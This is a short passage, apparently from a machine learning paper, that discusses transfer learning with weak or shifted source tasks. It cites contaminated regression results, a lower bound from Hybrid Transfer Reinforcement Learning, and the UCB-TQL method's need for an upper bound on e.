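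The results on contaminated regression don't conflict with this, because there every clean task has enough data to be informative by itself. The risk comes from large collections of weak sources. In reinforcement learning, *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound for an agent with data from a source whose dynamics have shifted, and reduces the number of samples needed by giving the agent additional prior information. UCB-TQL also depends on such information, since it requires an upper bound on $e$. This favours using a few source tasks that an engineer has reason to believe are related to the target over many that nobody has checked.
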